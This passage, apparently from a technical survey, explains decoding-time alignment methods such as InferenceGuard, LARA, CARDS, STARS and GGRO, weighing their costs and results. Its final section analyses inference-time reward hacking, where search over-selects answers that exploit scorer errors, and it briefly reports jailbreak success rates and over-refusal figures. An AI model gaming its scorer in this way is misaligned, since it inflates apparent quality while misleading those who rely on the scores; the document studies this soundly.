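If every sampled block fails, InferenceGuard records which tokens appeared at each position in the failed blocks, subtracts a large number from the base model's logits for those tokens at those positions, and samples again. For example, if the failed blocks began with "First" or "Sure", the next ones must begin with something else.

This makes the new samples more varied, but when a block fails because of one dangerous word, the rule also forbids every harmless word around it from appearing in the same position. Ji and colleagues argue that sampling blocks from the base model keeps the KL divergence small, which preserves fluency. That argument is weaker when the decoder has forbidden many of the base model's most likely tokens.

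Resampling doesn't guarantee success either. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a good selection rule doesn't determine how many samples the decoder will need. The Alpaca results show that InferenceGuard can return an answer over the budget when its search fails. A developer who needs the limit to hold every time could return a fixed refusal instead, as long as the cost model accepts it. This would make the system somewhat less helpful.

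### What the budget measures

Even a perfect search would guarantee only that the total cost, as scored by the cost model, stays within the budget. If the cost model misses one harmful answer in 20, InferenceGuard can return that answer and still record a safety rate of 100 per cent. A search for high reward may also favour the harmful answers that the cost model misses. The experiments can't reveal these errors because the same cost model guided the search and measured the safety rate.

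The budget of 10 does not correspond to a fixed level of harm. Cost models differ in scale, so the same number could be stricter with one than with another. A developer would have to read answers near the limit to find out what it permits.

The negative average costs raise another problem. Ji and colleagues consider it natural to assume that safety costs are non-negative, but the averages in their results show that this cost model can return negative numbers. Harmless text can then offset harmful text, so an answer can meet the limit even when one part of it is much worse than the limit was meant to allow. For example, with a budget of 10, an answer that begins with passages costing −8 in total can go on to include one that costs 15, which would exceed the budget on its own, and still finish at 7.

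Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work. They expect that the method can be extended to jailbreaks but haven't established whether its guarantee would still hold.

### Computing the penalty with LARA

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues released in July 2026, keeps the weighted score but computes the weight from a limit. The user chooses a maximum average cost, $\tau$, and LARA looks for the policy that solves

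$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|p)\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau$$

For a fixed weight $\lambda$, the solution has the same form as the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This leaves only $\lambda$ to find. The right value minimises

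$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]+\lambda\tau$$

The slope of $g$ is $\tau$ minus the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$. If $g$ reaches its minimum at some $\lambda>0$, the slope there is zero, so the average cost equals the limit $\tau$. If the average cost is already within the limit at $\lambda=0$, no penalty is needed.

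The base model writes several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set, and the reward and cost models score them. Reweighting these answers gives an estimate of the slope for any trial value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost, so a binary search finds the right value quickly. LARA then passes $r-\lambda c$ to whichever decoder the user has chosen.

The two answers from the start of this section show how it works. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either, with $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0.5$:

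| $\lambda$ | Chance of detailed instructions | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.96 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2.55 | 25% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.24 | 1.48 |

LARA would choose 2.55, the smallest penalty that meets the limit. The policy would still give the dangerous instructions a quarter of the time, and each such answer would have a cost of four times the limit. The limit holds only on average, over both answers and prompts, so low costs on harmless requests can offset high costs on dangerous ones. The average can also exceed the limit if dangerous prompts are more common in use than in the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher resulting values of $\lambda$, but they don't prove that this is enough.

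### How far LARA's guarantee reaches

Chittepu and colleagues state that the average-cost guarantee applies directly to best-of-N, but that the computed weight is only a heuristic for token-by-token decoders. The claim about best-of-N needs some care, because best-of-N doesn't sample from $\pi_\lambda$. In the example with $\lambda=2.55$, the refusal scores higher, so best-of-N returns the instructions only if every sample contains them. The average cost is then 1.00 with one sample, 0.50 with two and 0.13 with four, so it matches the limit only with two samples.

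In the experiments, however, the computed weight worked well with best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. With smaller weights, the average cost exceeded the limit, while larger weights met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The computed weight also met the limit on the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

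LARA's finite-sample theorem shows that, with bounded scores and a sufficiently curved $g$, the estimated weight approaches the right value as the numbers of calibration prompts and answers per prompt grow. But the error bound contains a very large constant. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the largest weight considered is 2, and $\beta=1$, one term is about $82{,}000/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of answers per prompt. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take more than 600 billion answers per prompt, so the support for using a small calibration set comes from the experiments.

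For Llama-3.2-3B, the computed weight was 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues compared it with weights of 0 and 2.0 on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the answers with separate reward and cost models. At 0.6, Best-of-N, the strongest decoding-time method, gave more helpful answers than SafeDPO, which retrains the model on preference and safety labels, and the two were about equally harmless. With a weight of 0, which removes the penalty, Best-of-N's answers were very harmful. A weight of 2.0 made them less helpful and only slightly safer than 0.6 did. Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

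The token-by-token decoders were less helpful than the base model but more harmless. CD-Q was the most harmless of them, and it became steadily more harmless as the weight increased. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its lead over ARGS to its value function.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the same best-of-N answers, its scores barely changed between weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the separate reward and cost models. Their explanation is plausible, but a low correlation doesn't prove that a judge's ratings are correct. The steering models and the judges may also share some errors, so the evidence that LARA makes answers safer is weaker than the evidence that it controls the average score from the cost model.

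With best-of-N, LARA can also work with a hosted model that hides its probabilities. *Safety Game*, a proof of concept presented at ICML in 2026, is also designed for such models. It treats the choice between a safe but uninformative answer and a helpful but risky one as a zero-sum game. A linear programming solver computes the balance between the two answers while the system is responding.

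## What the search costs and how the cost has been cut

The extra work in a search depends mostly on how many tokens the base model generates, how many times the decoder calls the scorer, and how many steps must run one after another. The first two determine how much computation an answer takes, and the third determines how long the user waits.

The table compares the methods on a 100-token answer with 10 candidates at each choice. It assumes the decoder runs candidates in parallel wherever it can.

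| Method | Tokens generated | Scorer calls | Generation steps in sequence | Scoring rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Blockwise best-of-10, 20-token blocks | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| Controlled Decoding, tokenwise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ARGS | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO-MCTS, 10 simulations per token | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
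| DeAL, 32-token lookahead | up to 32,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 100 |

ARGS generates only 100 tokens, but its reward model scores 10 candidates at every position. Tokenwise Controlled Decoding needs one scorer call per position, and the scorer can run at the same time as the base model. PPO-MCTS, at least in its basic form, can't run its simulations in parallel because each one depends on the results of earlier ones.

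DeAL generates 32,000 lookahead tokens (10 candidates × 32 tokens × 100 positions), or slightly fewer in practice because a lookahead stops when it reaches the end of the text. Even with all 10 lookaheads running in parallel, the decoder takes 32 steps to add one token, so the user waits about 32 times as long as with ordinary decoding. Lookahead slows NeuroLogic A*esque in the same way, although its word check takes almost no computation.

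Scorer calls also differ in how much compute they take. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* that developers usually train a reward model from a language model like the one it steers, so one pass through either takes about the same compute. DeAL used much smaller reward models, so its 1,000 calls took little compute compared with generating its 32,000 tokens.

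### Stored states, memory and batching

To process a token, a language model compares it with every token before it. The model can store its intermediate results for the earlier tokens, called attention states, and reuse them at the next step. This reduces the number of token positions it must process to write 100 tokens from 5,050 (1 + 2 + … + 100) to 100, not counting the prompt.

A scorer that reads from left to right can save work in the same way. Rating ARGS's 1,000 candidates from scratch requires processing 50,500 token positions, but only 1,000 if the reward model reuses its stored states. Best-of-10 also processes 1,000, because each of its 10 scorer calls reads a 100-token answer, although ARGS makes 100 times as many calls. ARGS needs 100 rounds to do this work, while best-of-10 can do it in one. Khanov and colleagues conclude that, with stored states, ARGS requires more computation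 than ordinary decoding by a constant factor of $k$, the number of candidates at each step.

Running candidates in parallel increases waiting time by less than it increases the number of tokens generated. A graphics processor (GPU) spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and it can apply the same loaded weights to several texts at once, so writing ten answers together may take little longer than writing one. This helps most when the GPU would otherwise be idle. On a busy server, other users' requests already fill the batch, and ten candidates for one user take up places that those requests could use.

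The model also stores separate states for each text in the batch. For Llama-3.1-8B at the usual 16-bit precision, these take about 0.13 megabytes per token, so ten 100-token answers need only 0.13 gigabytes. In tests reported in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, ARGS with an 8-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size used about 30 gigabytes of GPU memory, most of it for the two sets of weights. Best-of-64, run in batches of 16, used about 44 gigabytes.

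### A 10,000-token reasoning trace

Many current models work through a problem in a long reasoning trace before they answer. A trace of 10,000 tokens is 100 times as long as the answer in the first example, and almost every count in the table grows by the same factor. ARGS makes 100,000 scorer calls, and blockwise best-of-10 makes 5,000. DeAL generates up to 3.2 million lookahead tokens in 320,000 sequential steps. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, ordinary decoding takes 200 seconds and DeAL takes about an hour and 47 minutes, not counting the time for scoring.

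Only best-of-10 keeps the same number of scorer calls, 10, but its memory use grows. With Llama-3.1-8B, the stored states for ten traces take up about 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model's weights. Blockwise decoding avoids most of this memory use because its candidates differ only in the current block, so the decoder can store the rest once.

The number of comparisons between tokens is roughly half the square of the text's length, so 100 tokens require about 5,000 comparisons and 10,000 tokens require about 50 million. A 32-token lookahead covers only 0.3 per cent of a 10,000-token trace. Looking ahead by a third of the trace at every token would take more than 300 million lookahead tokens.

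### Drafting the lookahead with a small model

Huang and colleagues suggested that a model that needs less compute could write DeAL's lookaheads. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, published at NAACL 2025, combines this idea with speculative decoding, an existing way to speed up a large model. A small draft model writes several tokens, one at a time. The large model then checks them in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Checking the tokens this way is much faster than having the large model write them.

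The new decoder adds a scorer to this check:

1. The draft model writes a lookahead of $d$ tokens.
2. The large model checks it and accepts the first $n$ tokens. The scorer rates the text up to that point.
3. If both $n/d$ and the rating exceed their thresholds, the decoder adds all $n$ tokens to the answer.
4. If the large model rejects too much of the draft, it writes a token or more itself, and the draft model adds a lookahead for the scorer to rate.
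5. If the rating is still too low, or the large model accepted a draft that the scorer rated poorly, the decoder compares the large model's top $k$ next tokens, using lookaheads from the draft model.

The decoder therefore runs the compute-heavy comparison of candidates only when the simpler methods fail. If the draft has 10 tokens, the large model accepts eight, and the scorer approves, the decoder adds eight tokens after 10 runs of the small model and one of the large model. A full search with 10 candidates and 10-token lookaheads would have generated 800 tokens with the large model to add the same eight tokens.

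The researchers tested the decoder on CommonGen, where the output must include all the keywords, and on giving harmless answers to HH-RLHF prompts. The table shows the results for each large model with its smallest draft model.

| Task and large model | Greedy (%) | Full lookahead (%) | Speculative lookahead (%) | Speed relative to full lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, OPT-13B | 60.8 | 93.1 | 79.8 | 5.54× |
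| Keywords, Bloomz-7.1B | 88.3 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 3.49× |
| Keywords, Qwen1.5-7B | 85.7 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 3.01× |
| Harmlessness, OPT-13B | 80.3 | 91.75 | 87.85 | 12.15× |
| Harmlessness, Bloomz-7.1B | 72.1 | 87.6 | 82.2 | 3.24× |
| Harmlessness, Qwen1.5-7B | 91.75 | 97.15 | 95.55 | 5.38× |

Speculative lookahead kept between 50 and 70 per cent of the improvement that full lookahead made over greedy decoding. The abstract describes this as no significant loss of performance, which is too generous for OPT-13B. On the 1,000 keyword tests, about 130 more of that model's sentences missed a keyword with speculative lookahead than with full lookahead. The abstract also reports speed-ups of 2.2 to 12.15 times, but the lowest for the speculative decoder is 2.96. The 2.2 matches a simpler variant in which the draft model writes every lookahead and the large model doesn't check them.

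That variant is a strong competitor. With OPT-13B, it ran 5.4 times as fast as full lookahead on the keyword task and included all the keywords slightly more often than the speculative decoder (81.7 per cent). The speculative decoder has a clearer advantage on harmlessness, where it ran 12.15 times as fast as full lookahead, compared with 7.17 times for the variant, but scored about two percentage points lower.

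The researchers calculated these speeds from the number of calls to each model and ignored the scorer's running time, which they found negligible. A large reward model would reduce the gain. They also left batching to future work, so the figures don't show how the decoder would perform on a server with many users.

### Rejecting a segment before it becomes an answer

Best-of-N uses most of its tokens on answers that it discards. Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS) is designed to detect bad answers earlier. The base model writes a short segment, and the reward model scores the text so far. If the score is too low, the decoder discards only that segment and samples another.

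CARDS ends a segment where the base model becomes unsure what to write next. It measures this with entropy:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and an entropy of 1.5 corresponds to a choice among about 4.5 equally likely tokens. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and less so at the start of a new one, so a jump in entropy often marks a natural break. A length limit, for example 32 tokens, keeps segments from running too long.

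The decoder accepts a segment with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\exp\left(\frac{r-\tau}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

where $r$ is the rating of the text so far and $\tau$ is a threshold that rises as the answer grows, because longer texts tend to receive higher ratings. If $\tau=4$ and $\beta=0.7$, a segment that brings the rating to 4 always passes and one that brings it to 3.3 passes 37 per cent of the time.

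Li and colleagues measured the cost of 100 answers to HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA-7B. The first two columns give averages per answer.

| Method | Base-model calls | Scorer calls | Minutes for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| *TreeBoN* | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS took 68 per cent less time than best-of-20, and 80 per cent less with Mistral-7B, but it still generated 6.5 tokens for every token in the final answer. The comparison puts ARGS at a disadvantage, because 5,120 scorer calls for 128 tokens works out to 40 candidates per token, four times as many as Khanov and colleagues used in their main experiments. *TreeBoN*, a tree search that also scores partial answers, came much closer to CARDS than ARGS did.

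The saving in computation may not reduce waiting time. Best-of-20 took about as long per model call as CARDS, which suggests that the 20 samples ran one after another. A decoder with enough memory could run them together, but CARDS has to accept one segment before it can start the next. In the GGRO experiments, best-of-64 took only 200.7 minutes for 100 answers of similar length, despite generating at least three times as many tokens as best-of-20. This is probably mainly because it generated samples in batches of eight, although the models also differed.

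CARDS's answers were at least as good as those of the slower methods. GPT-4 rated its LLaMA-7B answers 6.28 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.05 for TreeBoN, 5.82 for ARGS, 5.80 for best-of-20 and 5.76 for a PPO-tuned model. CARDS improved safety only slightly. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, 93 per cent of attacks succeeded with CARDS, compared with 100 per cent without steering.

These efficiency tests used 128-token answers. Li and colleagues found that ratings of segments that end at a natural break predict the final rating well, but *TreeBoN* found little correlation for longer answers. If the ratings become unreliable, CARDS could reject good segments and accept bad ones, and its savings would be worth much less.

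### Equal segments for a busy server

Natural breaks come at different places in different answers, which is inefficient when a server processes many requests together. Suppose three requests have segments of 8, 12 and 32 tokens. If the server scores all three at once, the first two must wait for the third, and the GPU wastes 44 of the 96 available token slots. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making every segment the same length. All requests pause after, say, 15 tokens, and the reward model scores the segments together.

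They measured the speed on one GPU with 64 requests at a time, counting only tokens that the decoder accepted:

| Method | Tokens per second | Tokens discarded per rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 210.0 | none |
| CARDS | 120.5 | 45.2 |
| STARS, 15-token segments | 185.0 | 15.0 |
| STARS, 30-token segments | 195.0 | 30.0 |

STARS was about 54 per cent faster than CARDS in this test. Part of the difference may come from how Quamar and colleagues ran CARDS. CARDS lost 45.2 tokens on average, which suggests that its segments could grow well beyond the 32-token limit that Li and colleagues give as an example. The server also didn't overlap generation with scoring, though doing so could have used some of the idle time.

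The more serious doubt is whether STARS did much steering in this test. It ran at 88 per cent of the speed of ordinary sampling, so rejected segments and scoring together took at most 12 per cent of its time, and it can have rejected only a small share of its segments. The win rates reported with these speeds were 51.2 per cent for STARS with 15-token segments and 51.5 per cent for CARDS, where 50 per cent means no improvement. If they come from the paper's usual 300 prompts, they are too close to 50 per cent to show that either method improved the answers.

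In the main quality comparison, STARS won or tied against ordinary LLaMA-7B answers 60.2 per cent of the time, and CARDS did so 64.5 per cent of the time. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.5 and 69.8 per cent. CARDS was ahead on both models, although Quamar and colleagues describe the quality of STARS as matching it. STARS has a simpler schedule and may well be faster when it steers harder, but this evidence doesn't measure its speed in that case.

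They also argue that fixed checks catch confident errors, such as an invented citation, which wouldn't raise the entropy enough to end a segment. Checking sooner limits wasted tokens, but it improves accuracy only if the reward model detects that the citation is false. The experiments don't test this separately.

### Nudging a few tokens with GGRO

CARDS and STARS can only choose from text the base model generates. Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO) uses the reward model to propose a different token. Like CARDS, it ends a segment where entropy is high. It then uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how the rating would change if another token replaced the current one. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

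The decoder puts the most promising token at the start of the segment and lets the base model write the rest again. It repeats this a few times, up to eight in the main experiments, and keeps the version with the highest rating. The inserted tokens made up 9.7 per cent of the text at the setting used for safety prompts. The paper's formula has a minus sign that would select the token expected to lower the rating, but this is probably a misprint, since the description and the results imply the opposite.

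The table compares GGRO with other decoders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The times are for 100 prompts. Answers were limited to 150 tokens on HH-RLHF and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the HH-RLHF answers out of 10. In the attacks, each harmful request came with an opening that made the model appear to have already agreed.

| Method | HH-RLHF, minutes | MMLU-Pro, minutes | HH-RLHF score | Successful attacks (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) |
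|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | not reported | not reported | 8.03 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| ARGS | 211.6 | 1,455.0 | 8.12 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Best-of-64 | 200.7 | 1,293.3 | 8.67 | 34.3 | 52.5 |
| CARDS | 92.4 | 528.3 | 8.41 | 35.6 | 50.3 |
| GGRO | 252.2 | 366.7 | 8.75 | 26.2 | 54.0 |

On short answers, GGRO was slower than ARGS and best-of-64, and took almost three times as long as CARDS. On MMLU-Pro, it was the fastest of the steered decoders, about four times as fast as ARGS, but still took 3.7 minutes per question.

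GGRO's clearest gain in quality over best-of-64 is in resisting attacks. Its lead in helpfulness is negligible, with 45.3 per cent wins and 44.7 per cent losses in direct comparisons on 150 prompts. On MMLU-Pro, it led by about three questions out of 210. GGRO was safer but also refused more harmless requests, 3.6 per cent in a separate test compared with 0.4 per cent for best-of-64.

The speed on long answers depends partly on a looser setting. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers raised the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0, which makes the decoder intervene less often. When they made the same change on 100 attack prompts, the attack success rate rose from 26 to 38 per cent, the same rate they found after removing the gradient guidance. A developer who needs the protection on long answers would therefore probably have to accept a slower decoder than the MMLU-Pro figure suggests.

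### Faster guidance for diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in, usually beginning where it is most confident. A decoder can steer the model by adding the reward model's gradient to the logits for each blank. This is slow because every filled blank changes both the model's predictions and the gradient, so the decoder must recalculate both.

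*FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) tested which of these calculations the decoder could reuse. Reusing the gradient for several tokens did little harm, but reusing the model's predictions was harmful. Two tokens can each be likely alone but conflict when used together, and steering raised the share of prompts with at least one such conflict from 58 to 90 per cent. In one example, a guided decoder that filled several blanks at once wrote 5² where the calculation needed 8², and reached the wrong answer.

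FastGuide picks eight blanks, calculates the gradient once for all of them, and fills them one at a time. After each token, it updates the model's predictions only near the last filled blank and the next one, and uses stored states for the rest of the text. If the best token for a blank has a probability below 0.5, FastGuide leaves that blank for a later round. Filling eight blanks takes one full run of the diffusion model, seven partial runs and one gradient calculation, instead of eight full runs and eight gradient calculations.

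The table gives results for Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, on prompts from two benchmarks. Each method generated four answers per prompt, each up to 128 tokens long. The reward is the highest of the four ratings from the model that steered the search. A separate language model scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | JudgeBench, seconds per answer | Reward | Separate judge | RM-Bench, seconds per answer | Reward | Separate judge |
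|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no guidance | 10.8 | 1.52 | 3.97 | 6.3 | 4.41 | 4.06 |
| Full guidance | 37.3 | 2.53 | 4.05 | 22.9 | 5.42 | 4.15 |
| FastGuide | 9.6 | 2.08 | 4.02 | 6.2 | 4.70 | 4.04 |

Across two models and three benchmarks, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times as fast as full guidance and kept most of its reward. It took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as best-of-4 and always had a higher reward. But the separate judge scored FastGuide above best-of-4 in only two of the six comparisons, below it in three, and the same in one, and the differences were very small. FastGuide makes guidance fast enough to be practical, but on this evidence best-of-4 produces equally good answers in about the same time.

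### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Whether search or fine-tuning is cheaper depends on how many answers the model will write. Suppose that a suitable scorer already exists, so search has little or no advance cost. If $F$ is the cost of fine-tuning, $c_s$ the cost of an answer with search and $c_o$ the cost with ordinary decoding, the two approaches cost the same after

$$N=\frac{F}{c_s-c_o}$$

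answers. Below that number search is cheaper, and above it fine-tuning is.

In Li and colleagues' timings, best-of-20 took 2.35 minutes per answer, so one ordinary answer should take roughly 0.12 minutes if the samples ran one after another. The table assumes, for illustration, that fine-tuning takes 100 hours on the same hardware. The actual time depends on the model, the data and the training method.

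| Method | Extra minutes per answer | Answers before fine-tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2.23 | about 2,700 |
| ARGS, 40 candidates | 2.27 | about 2,600 |
| CARDS | 0.64 | about 9,300 |

If fine-tuning took 1,000 hours, each number in the last column would be ten times as large. A public chatbot could still exceed all of them within a day, but a researcher trying five reward models on 300 prompts each would fall far short.

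The calculation applies to each objective separately, so search has an advantage when many users want different things. Suppose 50 customers each have their own reward model and need 1,000 answers. CARDS would add about 535 hours of computation in total, while fine-tuning 50 models at 100 hours each would take 5,000 hours. Methods that need a trained value function, such as Controlled Decoding, lose some of this advantage because they also require training in advance.

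Choosing between search and fine-tuning on compute alone makes sense only if both give equally good answers. CARDS scored higher than the PPO and DPO models in Li and colleagues' tests, but DPO scored much higher than DARWIN on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for answer length.

### Access to the model

How much of the model a user can reach may rule out a method before cost matters:

| What the decoder needs | Methods |
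|---|---|
| Finished answers only | best-of-N, including LARA with best-of-N |
| Continuations of a partial answer | blockwise Controlled Decoding, weak-to-strong search, STARS |
| Next-token probabilities | NeuroLogic A*esque, DeAL, ARGS, tokenwise Controlled Decoding, PPO-MCTS, speculative lookahead |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, to calculate entropy | CARDS, GGRO |
| The model's internal state | InferenceGuard with its critic |

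GGRO and FastGuide also need the reward model's gradients, so they can't use a reward model that returns only a score through an online service. Speculative lookahead needs a draft model with the same vocabulary as the large model, usually one from the same family.

A version of ARGS could work with a hosted model that reveals only a few top probabilities, but the user would have to send a separate request for every token, and the delays would add up quickly. Blockwise methods need far fewer requests, but the service must let the user supply the beginning of an answer. In early 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote that no provider gave users complete access to logits during decoding. Providers themselves have that access and could run any of these methods on their own servers.

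Cost has probably been the larger obstacle to adoption. A December 2024 paper on speculative lookahead, written partly by researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, attributed the "low adoption in practice" of lookahead decoding to its expense. The tests of CARDS, STARS, GGRO and FastGuide use open models and standard benchmarks. Their timings show what the methods cost in a laboratory, but the costs could be quite different in a product with many simultaneous users.

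## When search exploits errors in the scorer

A stronger search finds texts with higher scores, but those texts aren't always better. In an early and extreme example from machine translation, the score was the translation model's own probability.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable translation. It starts from the result of an ordinary beam search and works through the tree branch by branch. It abandons a prefix only when its probability falls below that of the best finished translation so far. Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so this pruning can't lose the best one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German:

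| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The searches that produced better translations usually failed to find the most probable one. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports a similar test in which BLEU peaked at a beam size of 10 and fell with larger beams as translations became too short.

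Correcting the score for length removed most of the harm from exact search. On the roughly half of the sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU and a beam of 10 scored 37.0. When they divided each log probability by the text's length, exact search scored 36.4 and the beam scored 36.3, so exact search was no longer harmful but had no real advantage.

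### Why the winner is overrated

Any score can be written as true quality plus error. Suppose every answer to a prompt has a true quality of 5, and the scorer's error is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The average error is 0 for a single answer, 0.44 for the highest-scoring of two answers and 0.98 for the highest-scoring of ten, because selecting for a high score also selects for a positive error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

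Even when the scorer overrates the top-scoring candidate, that candidate can still be better than average. If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of the top candidate's lead over the mean score reflects higher quality, so sampling more candidates still gives better answers. Adding candidates lowers true quality only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse on average than those scoring just below them.

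This can happen even with a very accurate scorer. Suppose 999 answers in 1,000 have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer rates them without error. The other one is nonsense with a quality of 0, but an error of +2 gives it a score of 2. This scorer ranks 99.8 per cent of random pairs correctly, whereas the reward models in the ARGS and Controlled Decoding experiments agreed with people on 71 to 75 per cent. Best-of-N then gives:

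| Candidates | KL divergence (at most) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1.64 | 0.36 |

The score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but true quality peaks at 0.94 with about 31. With 1,024 candidates, the sample contains at least one nonsense answer 64 per cent of the time, and the search then always selects one.

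The KL column comes from a standard formula for best-of-N:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$N$ sampling from the base model can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score. Let $u$ be an answer's position in this ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The base model produces every value of $u$ equally often, while the best of $N$ samples has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This formula is exact when no two answers tie and an upper bound otherwise.

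The KL divergence grows slowly, reaching only 8.0 at 8,192 candidates, but best-of-$N$ multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring answers by almost $N$. Rare answers can therefore become much more likely even when the KL divergence is modest, which is a problem if the scorer overrates those answers.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual way to study this in a paper on scaling laws for reward model over-optimisation. They used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences. As optimisation against these models moved the output further from the base model, the gold score rose and then fell.

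### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how good any selection method can be when its reward model is imperfect. (This is a different group from the one behind DeAL.) The answer depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on answers from the base model, which is 0.004 in the example above. The other is coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces the answers that an ideal policy $\pi^*$ would give:

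$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the base model solves a problem one time in ten, and the ideal policy returns only the base model's correct answers, then $C=10$. A smaller $C$ means better coverage.

For best-of-N with enough candidates, the average shortfall in true reward compared with the ideal policy is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

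where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The part that shrinks with $N$ is the risk that no candidate is good. The part that grows is the risk that the winner is overrated. Since $N$ controls both, reducing one risk increases the other.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows with $\sqrt N$. At the best choice of $N$, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method's is proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, these shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-N can match the better rate if the ideal policy never needs to raise any answer's probability by more than a moderate factor, but only if someone tunes $N$. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a particular reward model will fail.

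Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting to limit the effect of errors. It aims to sample from

$$\pi(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's rating and $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The decoder draws $N$ answers, uses their ratings to estimate the threshold, and rejects every answer below it. It accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to its margin above the threshold, and returns the first one it accepts.

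This distribution is the exact solution when the drift penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers much more than KL does. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its margin, whereas in the exact solution of the RLHF objective it grows exponentially.

In the nonsense example with $\beta=0.05$, the threshold is 0.69. The pessimistic distribution returns nonsense 2.6 per cent of the time and has an average true quality of 0.87. The RLHF solution has an average true quality of at most 0.68, whatever the strength of its KL penalty. Best-of-31 does better than both, but a developer would have to know to stop at 31 samples.

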